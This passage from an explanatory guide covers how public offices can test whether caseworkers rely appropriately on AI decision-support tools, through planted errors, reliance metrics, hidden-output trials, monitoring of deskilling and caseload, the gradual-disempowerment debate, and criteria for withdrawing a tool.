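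The evidence for the health benefits is not strong, because the fall in injuries could plausibly be due to chance and the change in the index is only just statistically significant. But the result is good grounds for comparing outcomes and reasons as well as match rates. This matters most for tools that summarise, because they give no recommendation to match.

### Planted errors and measures of reliance

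An office can test whether a tool is helping caseworkers decide or deciding for them by checking what they do when it is wrong. The office takes closed claims for which specialists have agreed on the right answer, puts errors into some of the tool's outputs and asks caseworkers to decide the claims again. Another group decides the same claims without the tool, because people would get some of the harder ones wrong anyway.

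Allegheny County's call screeners went through an accidental test of this kind when they were shown faulty scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that their freedom to contradict the scores limited the harm. Doctors did less well in two experiments with planted errors. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute had physicians work with an AI system that misclassified fictitious patients. The physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the system.

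For the grants panel, the council could base the test on last year's applications. The tool might state that the lunch club never finished its last project, when page 4 of the application shows that it finished six months late. For another application, the tool might fail to mention that a safety certificate is missing. The test needs both kinds of error, because people who spot a false statement may still miss an omission.

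The council should not plant errors in live applications, because a club could lose its grant if nobody noticed. It should tell panellists that some practice cases contain errors, without saying which, and keep the results out of any decision about who serves next year. Panellists will probably be more alert in practice than in normal work, so they are likely to catch a smaller share of errors in real applications.

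#### How to calculate appropriate reliance

Reliance is appropriate when people follow the tool if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure this by recording each person's answer before and after she sees the advice. They then calculate two rates from the cases in which advice could turn a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse. Suppose a group of caseworkers produces these results:

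| First answer | Tool's answer | Cases | Appropriate response | Caseworkers did this in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switch to the tool's answer | 32 cases (80%) |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | Keep the first answer | 12 cases (40%) |

The tool led caseworkers to correct 32 wrong answers and to change 18 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 14. An office that measured only accuracy would see the gain but miss that caseworkers abandoned a right answer in 60% of the cases where the tool contradicted it.

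The caseworkers switched 80% of the time when the tool was right and 60% of the time when it was wrong. The 20-point gap measures how well they distinguish good advice from bad. The gap would be zero for people who always followed the tool or never did.

These measures work only for questions with a right answer, such as whether a claimant meets a medical criterion. There is no right answer when a panellist compares a cooker with a festival, so the council can only measure how much the tool's evidence changed her marks and check what she based her reasons on.

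#### Checking the reasons

A reviewer can read a sample of the reasons given for decisions alongside the case files and count how many cite a relevant fact that the tool did not supply. "The hall flooded" would count if the tool had omitted the flood, but "High risk of late completion" would not, because it only repeats the tool's forecast. The reviewer should judge whether each reason supports the decision before seeing the tool's output.

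People can accept a recommendation first and then look for a fact to support it, so a good reason does not prove that it led to the decision. Planted errors help detect this too. If caseworkers follow a false recommendation and still write persuasive reasons from the file, the office should give less weight to their reasons in other cases.

The tests are more informative together than separately:

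| Effect of showing the output | Planted errors that people catch | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large | Most | The tool informs people who still use their own judgement |
| Large | Few | The tool has substituted for them |
| Small | Most | People make the decisions, and the tool may add little |
| Small | Few | People usually agree with the tool, but follow it when it is wrong |

In the last row, the hidden-output test alone would be misleading. Caseworkers might agree with the tool on 94% of ordinary claims without seeing its output, and still defer to it on the few claims where it makes a serious mistake.

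### What can change after launch

Results from the first month may not hold in the third year, even if nobody changes the software.

People may check a tool less as they get used to it being usually right. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes experiments in which tools that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance. When such a tool later made mistakes, people were less able to detect even obvious ones. Spatola recommends testing whether officials can find errors after repeated use.

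This does not happen everywhere. At the end of the 17-month Colorado trial, supervisors still remembered that the score covered only family history, and Grimon and Mills saw no sign that workers had become too reliant on it. Growing agreement can also be sensible if the tool has improved, so the office should check whether people still catch the tool's errors as well as how often they agree with it.

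#### Loss of skill

People may also get worse at the work they have handed to a tool. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied procedures done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to point out such growths. Experienced doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after.

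Other researchers replied that the study was observational, so something else could have caused the drop. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may have missed more. The patients examined without AI in the second period may also have differed from those in the first. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, although they might quickly have come to expect the prompts. The study is a good reason to measure skill, but it does not establish how fast people lose it.

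A caseworker's skill is harder to see than a doctor's, but the office can track it by continuing to hide the tool's output for some claims. If specialists judge that 90% of the decisions on those claims were sound in the first year and 84% in the third, caseworkers may be losing skill. Harder claims or a heavier workload could also explain the drop, so the office should rule those out first. Deciding some claims without the tool also keeps caseworkers in practice.

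Skill loss makes the hidden-output test harder to interpret. After three years, decisions made without the output no longer show what caseworkers would have decided if the office had never bought the tool. The office can't recreate that comparison later, so it should keep the results from before launch.

#### Heavier caseloads and new uses

When a tool saves time, managers often assign more work. A caseworker with seven hours for 12 claims can spend 35 minutes on each. If her manager raises the number to 20, she has 21 minutes and may no longer have time to open the medical reports, even though the tool and the rules are the same. Lack of time was the main reason that Polish clerks rarely overrode their system.

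Other people may also start using an output for decisions its designers did not plan for. For example, Spanish judges can consider VioGén's ratings when they decide on restraining orders, although a judge hasn't done the police interview behind the rating. In the grants programme, the panel used the forecast of late completion to decide how to pay clubs, but next year's council might use it to reject applications before anyone reads them. The EDPS warns that automated systems often can't reliably recognise the limits of their own capabilities, so the council should not expect the tool to warn anyone that it is being used for a decision it wasn't designed for.

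If the vendor trains the next version on decisions that caseworkers made after seeing the tool's recommendations, the new version will learn partly from the old version's recommendations. Its agreement with caseworkers could then rise even as it becomes less accurate. Decisions from the hidden group are better training data because the tool did not directly influence them.

### The argument about gradual disempowerment

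*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that changes like these could add up across a whole society. It argues that governments, economies and cultures have served people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, enforce laws and take part in public life. If AI does more of this work, institutions need people less and have less reason to respond to them.

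People can lose influence over public decisions even if no AI system seeks power. Each office can have a sensible reason to automate, and those that refuse may look slow and expensive. Losing influence in one area can also make it harder to resist losing it in another. For example, people with less economic power have less influence on laws, and weaker laws give them less protection in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could eventually lose so much influence that they could not regain it.

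Critics object that people could use AI to defend their interests. A resident's AI system could read the council's rules, detect that grants no longer go to the projects residents want, and help her complain. Critics also point out that retired people do no paid work but still have political influence through their votes and legal rights. A defender can answer that votes and complaints work only if somebody in government has the power and a reason to act on them. It is also hard to say what evidence would refute a prediction about such a slow process.

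Tests in one benefits office can't settle this dispute. But Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to measure how much influence people still have, and a hidden-output trial does this for one kind of decision. The concern would become more credible if many offices found that their staff caught fewer errors each year and could no longer work without the tool, and less credible if staff stayed skilled and kept correcting the tools.

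### A monitoring schedule

The office can start with a large test and continue with smaller ones:

| When | What the office does |
| --- | --- |
| Before launch | Caseworkers decide closed claims without the tool, with its normal output and with planted errors |
| First three months | The software hides the output for a random half of live claims |
| Every month after that | The software hides it for a random tenth, and a reviewer checks a sample of reasons |
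| Every six months | Caseworkers repeat the planted-error test with new claims |
| Before a new model, a new use or a caseload increase of more than a fifth | The office repeats the tests it ran before launch |
| Once a year | Caseworkers spend a day without the tool, and the office publishes the results and decides whether to keep it |

With 1,000 claims a month, a random tenth gives 300 hidden claims per quarter. At the match rates in the first example, that is enough to measure the tool's effect to within about 5 points.

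If the first tests show that the tool clearly helps claimants, hiding its output could harm some of them. The office can then monitor mostly with closed claims, or have a second caseworker review the live claims decided without the output. The grants council decides once a year, so it should do most of its testing on old applications before each round.

### When to change or withdraw the tool

Before it sees any results, the office should decide which ones would lead it to change or withdraw the tool. Otherwise, managers who have already paid for the tool will be tempted to explain away bad results. These thresholds are suggestions, and an office where mistakes do more harm should set stricter ones.

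| Result | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Decisions are less accurate with the tool than without it | Switch it off |
| Caseworkers catch fewer than 80% of serious planted errors | Give them more time or change what the tool shows, then test again within three months and switch it off if there is no improvement |
| The tool has a large effect, and few reasons contain facts from the case | Treat its output as the decision until a new test shows otherwise, and check whether the law allows that |
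| The tool harms one group of claimants more than others | Stop using it for the affected decisions and review past cases |
| Decisions made without the tool get worse | Check the caseload and the difficulty of the claims, then give caseworkers more claims to decide unaided |
| The tool makes no difference to decisions, outcomes or time spent | Stop paying for it |
| Somebody uses the output for a purpose that the office has not tested | Stop that use until the tests are complete |

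Without such conditions, withdrawal can take a long time, as it did in Poland. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should be changed. The national audit office found the system ineffective and said it could lead to discrimination. The government decided to abolish it only after the Constitutional Court ruled against it in 2018.

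A named official should have the authority to switch the tool off without asking the vendor or the manager who bought it. The office also needs enough staff to continue without it. The yearly day without the tool shows how many claims caseworkers can decide unaided. If they decide 200 a day with the tool but only 120 without it, the office has to plan for the other 80 before it can safely withdraw the tool.
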